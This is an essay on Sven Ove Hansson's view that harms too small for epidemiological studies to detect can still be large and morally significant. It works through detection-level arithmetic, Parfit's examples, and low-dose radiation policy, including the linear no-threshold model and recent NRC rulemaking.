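# Sven Ove Hansson on the moral significance of undetectable effects

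## What an undetectable effect is and how large it can be

Sven Ove Hansson is a Swedish philosopher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm who has written widely on risk. His *List of Publications in English* (2016) includes both formal work on how a rational person revises beliefs and papers in toxicology journals, such as *The Detection Level* (1995). His book *Setting the Limit* (1998) examines the limits that the United States, Germany and Sweden place on workers' exposure to chemicals. *The Moral Significance of Indetectable Effects* (1999) considers whether effects that nobody can perceive can make an act wrong, a question the British philosopher Derek Parfit had made well known. Hansson holds that a harm that no study detects may still be large and may still matter morally.

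In *Seven Myths of Risk*, a talk at a conference of the Swedish environment ministry, Hansson (2000) said the most dangerous of his seven myths was the belief that if a serious risk exists, scientists will find it if they look. People learn that a chemical is dangerous mostly from epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, and when the studies find nothing, they often conclude that there is little to find. Whether this belief is a myth depends on how small an effect studies can detect, which is mostly a matter of arithmetic.

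### Detection and knowledge

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, defines detecting a phenomenon as establishing that it exists through an observation that is possible only if it exists. He asks the reader to imagine adding a small amount of hot water to a lake. No thermometer can detect the change, because the lake's temperature varies from place to place and from minute to minute by far more than the hot water can add. Yet we know from elementary physics that the lake is now warmer. One litre at 90 °C, poured into a lake that holds a million cubic metres at 10 °C, raises the average temperature by about eight hundred-millionths of a degree.

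The lake is an easy case because few theories are as secure as the physics of heat. To reason the same way about a chemical, toxicologists would need to understand how it acts in the body well enough to infer harm at doses where nobody can observe it. They sometimes have that understanding, but often do not. The example shows only that there can be reason to believe in an effect that nobody can detect.

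On a strict reading of the definition, counting cancers could never detect that a chemical causes cancer, because chance could in principle produce any count. Hansson applies the definition less strictly and treats an effect in a group of people as detectable when the excess of disease stands out from random variation by the usual statistical criteria. This weakens "possible only if" to "very improbable unless", and convention sets how improbable the excess must be.

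### Three substances

In his main illustration, Hansson imagines three substances, A, B and C, with 1,000 people exposed to each. Substance A gives 0.5% of them hepatic angiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels of the liver that almost nobody gets otherwise. Five people fall ill, and a doctor can identify each of them as a victim of A. Substance B raises the share who get leukaemia from 1.0% to 1.5%. This also adds five cases, but about ten people would have got leukaemia anyway, and nobody can tell which patients are the extra five. Substance C raises the share who get lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%, so about 105 people get it instead of 100.

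Each exposure causes five cancers, but the baseline risk, the share of people who would get the disease without the exposure, differs between the groups. The chance that B caused a given case of leukaemia in the second group is one in three, while the chance that C caused a given case of lung cancer in the third group is one in 21. Hansson calls the effect of B individually undetectable because it shows up in the group's statistics but no victim can be identified. He calls the effect of C completely undetectable because it looks like random variation even in the statistics.

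The arithmetic of the cases is right, but the claim about B is wrong for a group of 1,000 people. By convention, scientists call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. An unexposed group of this size would average ten leukaemias, but the actual number would vary, and chance would produce 15 or more about 8% of the time. So a study that found exactly the excess Hansson describes would not meet the usual criterion, even if the researchers knew the baseline risk perfectly.

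With 4,000 people exposed to each substance, the contrast comes out as he intended. Researchers would expect 40 leukaemias without B and find about 60 with it. The standard deviation, a measure of how far such counts typically scatter, is about 6.3, so the excess is 3.2 standard deviations, which very rarely happens by chance. For C, they would expect 400 lung cancers and find about 420. The standard deviation is 19, so the excess is only 1.05 standard deviations, and chance alone produces an excess at least that large about 15% of the time.

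The slip does no damage to Hansson's argument, but it brings out something that his labels hide. Whether an effect is detectable depends on the study as well as on the substance. Suppose n people are exposed, p is the baseline risk, and e is the excess relative risk, meaning the increase in risk divided by the baseline (50% for B, 5% for C). The excess to be expected, counted in standard deviations, is then

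e × √(np / (1 − p)).

A study four times as large therefore doubles the size of the effect relative to the noise. A harm of a given absolute size is also harder to detect when the disease is more common, which is why five cancers are easy to detect in the first group and undetectable in the third. The formula does not make C permanently undetectable. To have a firm meaning, "completely undetectable" must mean undetectable in any study that people could actually carry out.

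### The detection level

In his entry *Risk* (2007) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson observes that the common standards of statistical significance substantially reduce false positives but give no protection against false negatives. A false positive, or type I error, is concluding that there is an effect when there is none. A false negative, or type II error, is missing an effect that exists. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* reports that researchers planning a medical study conventionally allow a 5% chance of a false positive and a 20% chance of a false negative. The 20% is a planning target, and a study that is too small will have a much higher chance of a false negative even if it still applies the 5% test.

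The detection level, the subject of Hansson's 1995 paper, is the smallest effect that a study can be relied on to reveal. Its size depends on the chance of error we accept. In the example of substance C, 1,000 people are exposed, and we can allow a 5% chance of a false positive and a 5% chance of missing a real effect. If C were harmless, the number of lung cancers would average 100 with a standard deviation of 9.5, and a result would become significant at about 116. For the study to reach 116 in 95 cases out of 100, the true average has to be about 133, because the count will often fall below the average. The detection level is therefore about 33 extra cancers among 1,000 people, while C causes only five. Accepting a 20% chance of missing the effect lowers the level only to about 24.

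The same calculation for all three substances gives these approximate figures, again on the generous assumption that the researchers know the baseline risk exactly.

| Substance | Baseline risk | Excess relative risk | Extra cancers per 1,000 | Detection level with 1,000 exposed | Number exposed for reliable detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | near 0 | very large | 5 | 3 | 600 |
| B | 1.0% | 50% | 5 | 13 | 5,300 |
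| C | 10.0% | 5% | 5 | 33 | 40,000 |

A study that followed 40,000 people until death, all of them exposed to the same substance, would be very large, though not impossible. A workforce of 1,000 is much more common.

A study that finds no significant excess can thus rule out very little. *Interpretation of "negative" studies in occupational epidemiology* (1990) sets two criteria for reading a result as evidence of no effect. The estimated relative risk (the risk of the exposed divided by that of the unexposed) should be close to one, and the confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) should be narrow. On this view, lack of significance is irrelevant. If a study of 1,000 people exposed to C found the expected 105 lung cancers, the estimate would be 1.05, which is close to one, but the 95% interval would run from about 0.86 to 1.24. The result would be compatible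 with anything from 14 cancers prevented to 24 caused, so "no effect found" would be a poor summary of it.

### The ethical gap

Hansson estimates how large a harm can be and still go undetected. He starts from the rough rule of thumb that epidemiological studies can reliably detect an excess relative risk only if it is about 10% or greater. The more common fatal diseases, such as coronary heart disease and lung cancer, have a lifetime risk of the order of 10%. A 10% increase in such a risk adds one percentage point, so an exposure that kills one in every hundred people exposed to it may be indistinguishable from random variation even in the most sensitive studies.

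He compares this with the risks that people regard as too small to bother about. Many regulators use a limit of concern, known in law as *de minimis*, below which they treat a risk as needing no action. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) describes such criteria as widespread in United States risk regulation. For lethal risks, Hansson reports, the most commonly proposed limits are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. He adds that people's accepting these levels in practice does not make them acceptable, but his comparison relies only on the figures. Few people would give priority to a risk of one in a billion, and most would consider a risk of one in a hundred or one in a thousand a serious problem.

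Hansson uses the term "ethical gap" for the range between the smallest risk that studies can detect, 1 in 100, and the largest that is commonly thought acceptable, which is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The two differ by a factor of 100 to 10,000. A substance whose risk falls in this gap does more harm than almost anyone would knowingly tolerate, but studies may never detect that harm. Hansson proposes to bridge the gap partly with better knowledge of mechanisms and partly with caution, by dividing the doses found in studies by an uncertainty factor.

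For common diseases, even the largest possible studies would leave much of the gap open. Suppose an exposure adds 1 in 10,000 to a baseline risk of 10%. Detecting this with the same 5% error rates as before takes nearly 100 million exposed people, by the formula above. If the added risk is 1 in 100,000, one of the two most common limits of concern, it takes nearly ten billion, which is more people than are alive. These figures assume that chance is the only disturbance.

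Hansson's gap of two to four orders of magnitude applies to common diseases, which cause most deaths. The gap is narrower for diseases with a baseline close to zero. In the case of substance A, three cases are enough to reveal an effect, and they would be as conspicuous among 100,000 exposed people as among 1,000. An added risk of 3 in 100,000, already below the most lenient limit of concern, would then be detectable.

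### Is 10% the right figure?

Hansson states the 10% rule without deriving it, and the rest of his calculation depends on it. If chance is the only source of error, the rule fits a study of about 10,000 exposed people when the baseline risk is 10%. If the researchers have to estimate the baseline from an unexposed group, they need about 20,000 people in each group. For a disease with a baseline risk of 1%, detecting a 10% excess takes more than 100,000 exposed people even when the baseline is known. Because these numbers vary so much, the rule cannot be a law about sample size and is better read as a judgement about how far epidemiologists can trust a small difference once they have found it. Epidemiologists disagree about that, with some setting the threshold lower than 10% and others higher.

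Richard Doll, who did much to establish that smoking causes lung cancer, was much more cautious than Hansson. In *Weak Associations in Epidemiology* (1996), he wrote that odds ratios of less than about three are often due to chance, bias or confounding. An odds ratio compares the odds of a disease in two groups, where the odds are the number of people who get the disease divided by the number who do not. For rare diseases, it is nearly the same as the relative risk. Norman Breslow and N. E. Day, in a 1980 handbook quoted in the legal blog post *Small Relative Risks and Causation (General & Specific)*, set the threshold at a relative risk of 2.0, below which a result "may readily reflect some unperceived bias or confounding factor". A relative risk of 2 is an excess of 100%, ten times Hansson's figure. If no smaller relative risk could be trusted, an exposure might raise a 10% lifetime risk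 to nearly 20% without anyone being sure of it, and the ethical gap would be three to five orders of magnitude wide.

However, very large studies in recent decades have detected effects smaller than 10%. Siontis and Ioannidis, in *Risk factors and interventions with statistically significant tiny effects* (2011), collected statistically significant relative risks between 0.95 and 1.05. Substance C, at 1.05, is at the upper end of that range. With enough people, researchers can distinguish an excess of 5% or less from chance. This might suggest that the 10% rule is out of date and that the gap is closing.

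An estimate can differ from the truth because of bias as well as chance. Bias here means any systematic error in how the researchers choose, measure or compare the groups. Random errors tend to cancel as a study grows, so their effect on the estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people. A systematic error pushes every observation the same way, so it stays the same size whether the study has a thousand participants or ten million.

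Slight confounding, the mixing-in of some other cause of the disease, can mimic or hide an effect this small. Suppose that 20% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get lung cancer in their lifetime. In a general population where slightly more than 47% smoke, the overall risk is 10.0%. In a factory where 50% smoke, it is 10.5%, the same increase that substance C would cause, even if no worker was exposed to C. Researchers studying a thousand workers would probably dismiss the difference as noise. If they studied a million, they would find it highly significant and report a narrow confidence interval around the wrong answer. They can correct for smoking if they have asked about it and the workers have answered accurately, but even modest errors in the answers could create or conceal an effect of this size. If slightly under 45% of the workers smoked, the factory's rate would match the population's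 despite the cancers C caused.

Other errors mostly hide real effects. Employers' records of who handled what are seldom perfect, and *When is a null finding in register-based epidemiology convincing?* explains that mistakes unrelated to who falls ill generally make an association look weaker than it is. If a fifth of the people listed as exposed to C were never exposed, the risk in the listed group is 10.4% instead of 10.5%, and the study needs over 50% more participants to have the same chance of finding the excess.

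This makes Hansson's 10% seem a reasonable middle figure, somewhat optimistic by Doll's standards and somewhat pessimistic by those of the largest modern studies. His conclusion does not depend on the exact figure. Even if careful researchers with about a million exposed people could reliably establish an excess of 1%, free of bias, the smallest added risk they could detect in a common disease would be 1 in 1,000. That is ten times the most lenient limit of concern he could find, and a thousand times the strictest of the common ones.

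Doll took weak associations seriously. He argued that a weak association that is causal can matter more for public health than a strong one if the disease is common and many people are exposed to the agent. Some weak associations had proved to be of practical importance, such as that between lung cancer and other people's tobacco smoke. Others were still uncertain, such as that between childhood leukaemia and the magnetic fields of the electricity supply. To settle such cases, he wanted large studies or a joint reanalysis of many, followed by a separate effort to exclude bias and look for positive evidence of causation. For second-hand smoke that evidence was unusually good, because people already knew what the same smoke did to smokers, and this knowledge served the same purpose as physics in the lake example.

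## Why a harm that nobody can detect may still count morally

The one-line abstract of Hansson's 1999 paper describes it as a reassessment of Parfit's fifth "mistake in moral mathematics". In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) used the phrase for errors in working out how much good or harm an act does. The fifth is the belief that an act cannot be right or wrong because of its effects if nobody could perceive the effects of that particular act. Anyone who holds this belief will be inclined to dismiss undetectable harms too, although Parfit's own examples are rather different.

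### The torturers and the water cart

In Parfit's Harmless Torturers example, a thousand torturers face a thousand victims, each wired to a machine that delivers an electric current. When a torturer presses his button, the current rises slightly on every machine. No victim can feel the difference, but after a thousand presses all the victims are in agony. Each torturer can truthfully say that he made nobody's pain perceptibly worse. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, calls this excuse the inefficacy argument. According to this argument, one such act makes no difference to the outcome, so the outcome gives nobody a reason to refrain from it.

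Parfit's other example concerns a benefit. A thousand wounded men lie in the desert, suffering from thirst. A thousand other people each have a pint of water that they can pour into a cart, to be shared equally among the wounded. Each pint gives every wounded man a thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice.

Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, sets out Parfit's argument from this case. Suppose the cart already holds a hundred pints and the other 900 go in one at a time. If pain cannot become imperceptibly better or worse, then a wounded man's pain after each new pint is at least as bad as it was before. "At least as bad as" also seems to be transitive: if one pain is at least as bad as a second, and the second is at least as bad as a third, then the first is at least as bad as the third. Together, the 900 steps imply that a man who has drunk a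 whole pint is in at least as much pain as he would be after a tenth of a pint, which is absurd.

So either pain can change imperceptibly or "at least as bad as" is not transitive when it applies to pains. Parfit accepts that pain can change imperceptibly. On his view, people can be slightly wrong about how bad their own pain is, so each pint relieves every wounded man a little, and each torturer makes every victim's pain a little worse. Each torturer's small additions to the pain of a thousand victims come to "a great total sum of suffering", as much as if that torturer had tortured one person single-handed.

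Regan (2000), in *Perceiving Imperceptible Harms*, uses "ex nihilo" for the strange claim that a series of changes can leave a situation worse than it was at the start, even though none of them alters its value. Anyone who denies that pain can change imperceptibly must accept something like this about the torturers. Parfit need not, because on his view every press of a button does some harm.

Hansson also argues that an act whose own effects nobody notices may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause perceptible harm. This argument does not depend on imperceptible pains.

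### Shrader-Frechette's reply

Shrader-Frechette, an American philosopher who has written on technological risk, agrees with Parfit that such acts can be wrong but rejects his reasons. She thinks sets of acts are a poor basis for responsibility because it is hard to say which acts belong to the set and how much blame each agent should bear, and because an agent can always reply that the other acts have not happened or are unlikely to. She also objects that Parfit models all harm on pain, while the typical real case is painless exposure to a dangerous chemical.

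She proposes counting the raised probability of harm as an effect of each single act. Even if pain or illness begins only at a threshold, pressing the button or releasing lead into the air moves someone closer to it, which makes the next shock or dose more likely to hurt. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, similarly argues that people who act in this way do wrong because they ignore the risk that their act, together with the acts of others, will have a perceptible effect.

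Shrader-Frechette goes further and doubts that any physical act has truly imperceptible effects. An insecticide that causes no pain may still damage chromosomes or reduce respiration in cells, and scientists with good enough instruments could measure such changes. She therefore maintains that there are no imperceptible harms, taking "imperceptible" to mean "not measurable". Parfit used the word to mean that none of the people affected could ever notice a difference. Much of the disagreement disappears once the two meanings are separated, since a torturer's single step could be measurable and still go unnoticed. The puzzle about felt pain remains, but she regards it as marginal and limited to words like "red" and "painful" that we apply without comparing things to a standard.

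Her claim about measurement is hard to sustain in a case like Hansson's substance C, which causes five extra lung cancers among a thousand people when a hundred would occur anyway. She herself reports engineers' estimate that one rad (an older unit of absorbed radiation dose) causes about 0.0002 cancers in the person who receives it, so 25 rads each would cause five cancers among a thousand people. A dosimeter can measure the dose, and a laboratory may be able to find broken chromosomes in the blood. But neither can distinguish the five cancers from the several hundred that any thousand people can expect over their lifetimes. To infer the number of extra cancers from the dose or the chromosome damage, we need a curve relating dose to disease, which epidemiologists have to estimate from people whose excess of cancer was large enough to detect.

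Instruments can measure the exposure and perhaps some early damage, but we infer the added risk of cancer. We may be able to know about that risk without detecting it, as with the warming of Hansson's lake. This does not undermine her moral proposal, because we can hold people to account for raising a risk if there is good reason to believe they raised it, even if nobody can measure the increase.

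### The argument from substance C

Parfit's victims each suffer a harm too small to notice, and only the total is obvious. Substance C, by contrast, gives lung cancer to five people who would not otherwise have got it. They know they are ill, but the cause is hidden. A reader who thinks that an unfelt pain is a contradiction in terms can therefore still take case C seriously, and the case does not depend on whether "at least as bad as" is transitive.

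In 2004, Hansson rests his case mainly on how large undetectable harms could be. Their size matters only if deaths that nobody can trace count morally. The following argument for counting them is reconstructed from his example of substances A, B and C, and he does not set it out in this form.

1. Substance C harms as many people as substance A, and harms them as badly.
2. How bad a death is does not depend on whether anyone can trace its cause.
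3. In all other respects that matter morally, A and C differ only in what observers can find out.
4. Therefore the harm done by C matters as much as the harm done by A.

Hardly anyone would deny that the five people who get liver cancer from A matter.

The claim about tracing is the least controversial of the premises. A poisoner who makes his murders look like heart attacks does not make them any less bad. Tracing does have other consequences, however. Victims who know that their employer's chemical made them ill may suffer from that knowledge as well as from the disease, which could make A slightly worse in this respect. But people can also learn from a traceable death. In 1974, a few cases of hepatic angiosarcoma at one chemical plant in Kentucky alerted the world to the danger of vinyl chloride. A few extra lung cancers would have gone unnoticed, and the factory would have kept exposing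 new workers. Over the years, an undetectable harm is likely to kill more people than a detectable one of the same initial size, because nothing prompts anyone to stop it.

### Knowing about the five cancers

Hansson stipulates how many cancers C causes. In real life, nobody can know this about a substance whose effects no study can detect, at least not by observing the people exposed to it. A sceptic may therefore object that the example assumes knowledge we lack.

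This objection does not refute the argument, because the premises concern only how much the five cancers matter if they occur. But it is a serious objection to any practical use of the argument. For some agents, we do have theory that goes beyond what we can observe. Sumner and Gilmour (1995), in *Radiation Protection and Moral Theory*, write that there is probably no threshold dose below which ionising radiation causes no cancer, so even small doses may cause some premature deaths if enough people receive them.

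But we do not need certainty to give a harm some weight. If there is an even chance that C causes five cancers and an even chance that it causes none, the expected number is 2.5, and it would be odd to treat this as zero. Hansson does not think such calculations settle what we ought to do, but he rejects the view that whether an act is right depends on what actually happens. In his example, an engineer decides not to reinforce a bridge before a single heavy transport, although there is a 50% risk that it will collapse. If the bridge holds, that view implies that she did the right thing.

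That view is even less helpful with undetectable harm. The engineer finds out whether the bridge held, but the people who use substance C will never find out whether it killed anyone. If the rightness of their act depended on the actual deaths, they could never know whether they had acted rightly. Shrader-Frechette notes that the philosopher Bart Gruzalski made a related criticism of Parfit, arguing that Parfit's difficulties come from judging acts by their actual rather than their foreseeable consequences. Foreseeable risk is a standard we can apply, provided that there is some evidence about the risk.

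### Five victims, or more, or none in particular

An excess of five cancers can mean that more than five people were harmed. Suppose C makes lung tumours appear earlier in everyone who is going to get one. A few people who would have died of something else first now develop a tumour, and the count rises from 100 to 105. But everyone else whose cancer came early is worse off too. Unless C also protects some people, the excess is the minimum number of victims, and the true number could be much larger.

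The conclusion still holds, but this can bring the case closer to Parfit's. If five people lose 20 years of life each, the total loss is 100 years. Spread over the 105 patients, that is a little under a year each, which is a substantial harm even if no patient can tell that it has happened. Spread over all thousand workers, it is about five weeks each. If the loss were only a few minutes each, case C could no longer help us avoid the question of whether tiny harms add up to something important.

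The premise that A and C differ only in what observers can find out may be false. Whether a cell turns cancerous may be partly a matter of pure chance, in which case there might be no fact about which of the 105 patients would have escaped the disease without C. Almost nobody gets A's liver cancer without being exposed, so A would still have five definite victims, while C would have none.

This difference matters if an outcome can be bad only by being worse for some particular person. Those who think so can adopt Shrader-Frechette's view that C harmed each of the thousand workers by raising their risk, but then they have to say that C also harmed the roughly 895 who never get lung cancer, which many philosophers would dispute. It is simpler to say that an outcome is worse if more people get cancer, whoever they are. On that view, C is bad because we expect about five more cancers with it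 than without it, and we do not need to be able to identify the five, even in principle.

### Identified and statistical victims

Societies spend far more on saving people they can identify, such as trapped miners or patients waiting for a heart transplant, than on preventing the same number of deaths among people nobody can name in advance. Hansson observes that this preference is hard to defend, since the suffering seems the same, but he offers a defence in a note. We have stronger duties to our own children than to a neighbour's children, and stronger duties to those children than to strangers. Perhaps such relationships still carry some special weight for any stranger we can identify, and carry none only for people nobody has identified. The miners may then have a right to our help, whereas in the statistical case nobody in particular has such a right.

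This defence may explain why we owe more help to some people than to others, but it does not justify dismissing substance C, because it gives no reason to think we may harm people as long as we do not know who they are. Someone who leaves a bomb in a railway station cannot excuse himself by saying he did not know who would be passing.

Before the exposure, A's victims are as unknown as C's, because each of a thousand workers has an added risk of half a percentage point. Doctors can identify A's victims only when they fall ill. A preference for identified people could justify spending more on treating A's patients, but it cannot make exposing workers to C more acceptable.

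Hansson's own account of risk also provides the missing rights-holders. He proposes that everyone has a *prima facie* right, one that holds unless something overrides it, not to be exposed by others to a risk of harm. In case C, this right is at stake for all thousand workers, whom the employer can identify from the payroll.

Hansson can hold this view without believing that only the number of deaths matters. He describes a gas leak in a chemical factory that one repairman can stop, at a 90% risk of being killed. Releasing the gas instead would expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a one in a thousand risk of death. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and ten if the gas is released, but Hansson thinks that a rational person might still refuse to send him, because doing so would be unfair to one person and infringe his rights. Someone who agrees can still treat A and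 C alike, since both spread the same risk evenly over the same number of people.

### Undetectable benefits

If undetectable harms count morally, undetectable benefits seem to count too. Imagine a substance D that lowers the risk of lung cancer from 10.0% to 9.5%. It would spare five people in a thousand, but no study of a thousand people would reveal the effect, and none of the five would know they had been spared. The premises about A and C have exact counterparts for D. Parfit's water cart example also concerns a benefit, and he draws the same conclusion from it as from his example of the torturers.

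If undetectable harms can count morally, so can undetectable benefits, which means the argument cannot be used only in favour of caution. A manufacturer may claim that his product does good that nobody can detect, and he should be asked for his reasons, as should anyone who claims undetectable harm. The bare possibility that a substance causes a few cancers carries no more weight than the bare possibility that it prevents a few. We have reason to count an undetectable effect only when knowledge of mechanisms, or evidence from higher doses or similar substances, points in one direction. The argument therefore does not support a general fear of everything that studies have failed to find harmful.

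Counting benefits equally also does not mean that they can always offset harms. Hansson objects to standard risk analysis because it lets advantages for some people outweigh risks to others. He mentions a polluting industry that benefits Sweden as a whole, while the people who live near it bear all the health risk and get only a small share of the gains. If C harms the workers in a factory and D protects its customers, the workers have the same complaint as those neighbours. They would have much less to complain about if a single substance raised each worker's risk of a fatal disease by 0.5 percentage points and lowered their risk of another, equally bad disease by 0.6 points.

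### Responsibility and compensation

Even if the deaths caused by C are as bad as those caused by A, it may seem that nobody can be held responsible for them. Shrader-Frechette describes two American cases that show the difficulty. Between 1951 and 1962, about 400,000 servicemen were exposed to fallout from nuclear tests, and some marched to within 300 yards of the detonation point immediately afterwards. Thousands of them or their survivors later claimed that the radiation had caused injuries and deaths. By her account, the government replied that a single exposure was not enough to do perceptible harm and that the many other exposures required had not taken place. Courts had awarded benefits to only ten men.

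The other case concerns diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to pregnant women and that was later found to cause a rare cancer in some of their daughters. Many companies made it, and the victims could not show whose product their mothers had taken. Shrader-Frechette reports that a Michigan court held every manufacturer liable in proportion to its share of the state's market.

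With DES, there was little doubt about who the cancer victims were, but it was unclear which company had harmed which of them. With the soldiers, everyone knew who had exposed them, but nobody could tell which of the sick men had become ill because of the tests. Substance C resembles the soldiers' case. A court could apply the idea of market shares in reverse and make the employer pay each of the 105 lung cancer patients one twenty-first of the full compensation. If the full sum is $1 million, each patient gets about $48,000, and the employer pays $5 million, the right amount for five cancers. But the five true victims would get less than 5% of what they are due, and the other hundred patients would be paid for a disease that C did not cause.

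Legislators can also stop requiring proof in individual cases. In 1988, the year after Shrader-Frechette's paper, the United States Congress passed the Radiation-Exposed Veterans Compensation Act. Under the Act, veterans who took part in the nuclear tests and develop certain cancers no longer have to prove that the radiation caused them. It pays some veterans whom the tests did not harm, but it also pays those who were harmed and could not have proved it.

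Both solutions require that somebody have reason to believe the harm exists, and proportional payment also requires an estimate of its size. Without such a reason, blame is inappropriate too. In a note, Hansson asks whether a person can be said to risk an outcome that he cannot know he contributes to, and leaves the question open. A company that had no grounds for suspecting C has probably done nothing blameworthy, although five people have still died. Lawsuits put no pressure on a careless employer in such a case, because patients who have no idea what made them ill do not sue. Any protection for the workers has to come before they are exposed.

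## Exposure limits below the level that studies can detect

Hansson takes his example of the belief that scientists will find any serious risk if they look from radiation protection. *Radiation Risk in Perspective* (Mossman, Goldman and colleagues, 1996) sets out the official position of the Health Physics Society, an American association of radiation safety specialists. The Society recommended against quantifying the risk to people who receive less than 5 rem in one year, or 10 rem in a lifetime, on top of natural background radiation. (The rem is a unit of dose that accounts for how damaging each type of radiation is.) It said experts should describe the risk below those doses only in words, stressing that "zero health effects is the most likely outcome".

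Ten rem is 100 millisieverts (mSv). On the usual estimate, one sievert causes fatal cancer in about 5% of the people who receive it, so 100 mSv causes it in 0.5%, the same added risk as Hansson's substance C. (This estimate is two and a half times the older one that Shrader-Frechette reported.) For any one person, no effect is indeed the most likely outcome. But if a thousand people each receive 100 mSv and the estimate is right, we should expect five deaths, and the chance of no deaths is below 1%.

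Few studies could detect those deaths. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood), so an extra 0.5 percentage points is an excess relative risk of only 2.5%. To detect this with 5% error rates and a known baseline, researchers would need about 70,000 people who had each received 100 mSv. At 10 mSv each, they would need about seven million.

Hansson calls the Society's position untenable because undetectable effects may be much larger than most people realise. This is a good reply to anyone who infers that small doses are nothing to worry about, but he quotes only part of the statement. Mossman and colleagues also wrote that the possibility of effects at small doses should not be "entirely discounted", and that below 10 rem the risks are either too small to observe or non-existent. A risk of 1 in 200 could be too small to observe. The Society opposed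 calculating the risks at these doses, so the dispute is about whether an estimate based on theory is good enough to use where any effect would be too small to observe.

### The straight line and its critics

Under the linear no-threshold model, the added risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small the dose. The model's slope comes mainly from data on atomic bomb survivors, whose risk rises roughly in a straight line with dose above about 100 mSv. Below that, the data are too noisy to show the shape of the curve, and the model extends the line to zero. Shrader-Frechette and Persson (2001), in *Ethical Problems in Radiation Protection*, describe the model's adoption by the International Commission on Radiological Protection as an ethical precaution under uncertainty rather than a response to proven harm.

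The Health Physics Society has since changed its wording. *Radiation Risk in Perspective* (2019) advises against estimating risks from doses near or below natural background, which is about 3 mSv a year in the United States and 250 mSv in an average lifetime. It argues that the effects observed below about 100 mSv are not statistically different from zero. It also argues that cells repair damaged DNA, that some respond to a little radiation in ways that protect them later, and that a dose spread over years does less harm in laboratory studies than the same dose received at once. In *Health Physics Society Presentation to US NRC*, the Society's president, Lewandowski (2025), conceded that the limited evidence "cannot exclude small undetected risks" at the levels found in workplaces and the environment.

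The statistical reason is a weak argument against the straight line, because a study too small to distinguish the predicted risk from zero cannot rule out that risk. The biological reason is more relevant, because without knowledge of mechanisms we can learn little about effects that nobody can observe.

But repair does not by itself imply a safe dose. The staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission argued in 2012 that a threshold could exist only if repair were totally effective at low doses or if a single track of radiation could not do any damage. They saw no reason to think that the body's later defences work differently against tumours caused by radiation than against other tumours. Since these defences already fail in the many people who get cancer without extra radiation, a little more damage should make them fail slightly more often.

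This can be put mathematically. Let f(x) be the risk of cancer from a total amount of damage x, let b be the damage that occurs anyway, and let d be the damage a small dose adds. The added risk is

f(b + d) − f(b) ≈ f′(b) × d,

which is proportional to the dose even if f is strongly curved. This assumes that radiation adds to the same kind of damage that causes cancer anyway. It also leaves the slope unknown. If f curves upward, the slope at b is gentler than a line drawn from high doses would suggest, and the standard estimate is too high.

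Some critics think that low doses prevent cancer, an idea called hormesis. In the formula, d would then be negative, because a dose would set off more repair than damage. In 2015, supporters filed three petitions asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its rules on this basis. Their requests included raising the public's dose limit to the level allowed for workers. The Commission refused in 2021, finding no compelling evidence that hormesis was a valid basis for protection rules. A small protective effect is as hard to detect in people as a small harmful one, so supporters of hormesis also have to rely on evidence about mechanisms.

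*Risks of Exposure to Low-Level Ionizing Radiation* (2022), a background paper from the American Nuclear Society, finds no prior reason to expect a straight line to describe risk most accurately at every dose. It adds that no national or international radiation protection body has recommended a clearly defined alternative.

### What studies of nuclear workers find

The most informative study of low doses is INWORKS, which combines the records of 309,932 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, most of whom received small doses over many years. In the 2023 analysis by David Richardson and colleagues, 28,089 of the workers had died of solid cancers. The death rate from these cancers rose by 52% per gray of accumulated dose (90% confidence interval 27% to 77%). For the gamma rays and X-rays that most of these workers encountered, a gray is equivalent to a sievert. The estimated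 excess is therefore about 5% at 100 mSv and 1% at 20 mSv, roughly the average dose in the study.

INWORKS can get below Hansson's 10% because the researchers do not just compare exposed workers with everyone else. They ask whether the death rate climbs steadily with dose among workers of the same age, sex and country. A few workers with high doses then provide much of the information about the slope. Its standard error is roughly

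1 / (s × √D),

where D is the number of deaths and s is the standard deviation of the doses. With 28,089 deaths, a standard deviation of 0.04 gray would give a standard error of 0.15, about the precision that INWORKS achieved. The slope of 0.52 is then about three and a half standard errors from zero.

The weakness of this method is that results from workers with high doses may not apply to the others. Richardson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only doses up to 100 milligray, the range in which the Society finds no consistent evidence of harm. The slope roughly doubled, to 112% per gray, and the interval, from 45% to 180%, still excluded zero. When they used only doses below 20 milligray, the interval was too wide to exclude zero. The study has lowered the dose at which researchers can detect an effect, but many people receive much lower doses.

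Bias could also produce an excess as small as 5%. The researchers lacked smoking histories for most of the workers, so they checked whether the result depended on lung cancer. Leaving out deaths from cancers of the lung and its lining changed the slope only modestly, which makes smoking and asbestos unlikely explanations. A 2024 analysis of the same workers found that leukaemia deaths rose much more steeply, by about 270% per gray. Because leukaemia is rare, radiation causes fewer extra deaths from it than from solid cancers, but the increase is easier to detect.

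These results also bear on the claim that slow exposure is less harmful. If 20% of people would die of solid cancers without the exposure, a rise of 52% per gray means very roughly ten extra deaths per hundred people per sievert, twice the usual estimate. The uncertainty range includes the usual estimate, but nothing in the worker data indicates that this estimate is too high.

### American rules since 2025

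In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the linear model and the principle that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), and to consider fixed limits instead. The Commission's proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, published on 15 July 2026, keeps the model but drops ALARA. The Commission found no scientific consensus on a safe threshold for cancer and no alternative model ready for use. It cited an analysis concluding that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem.

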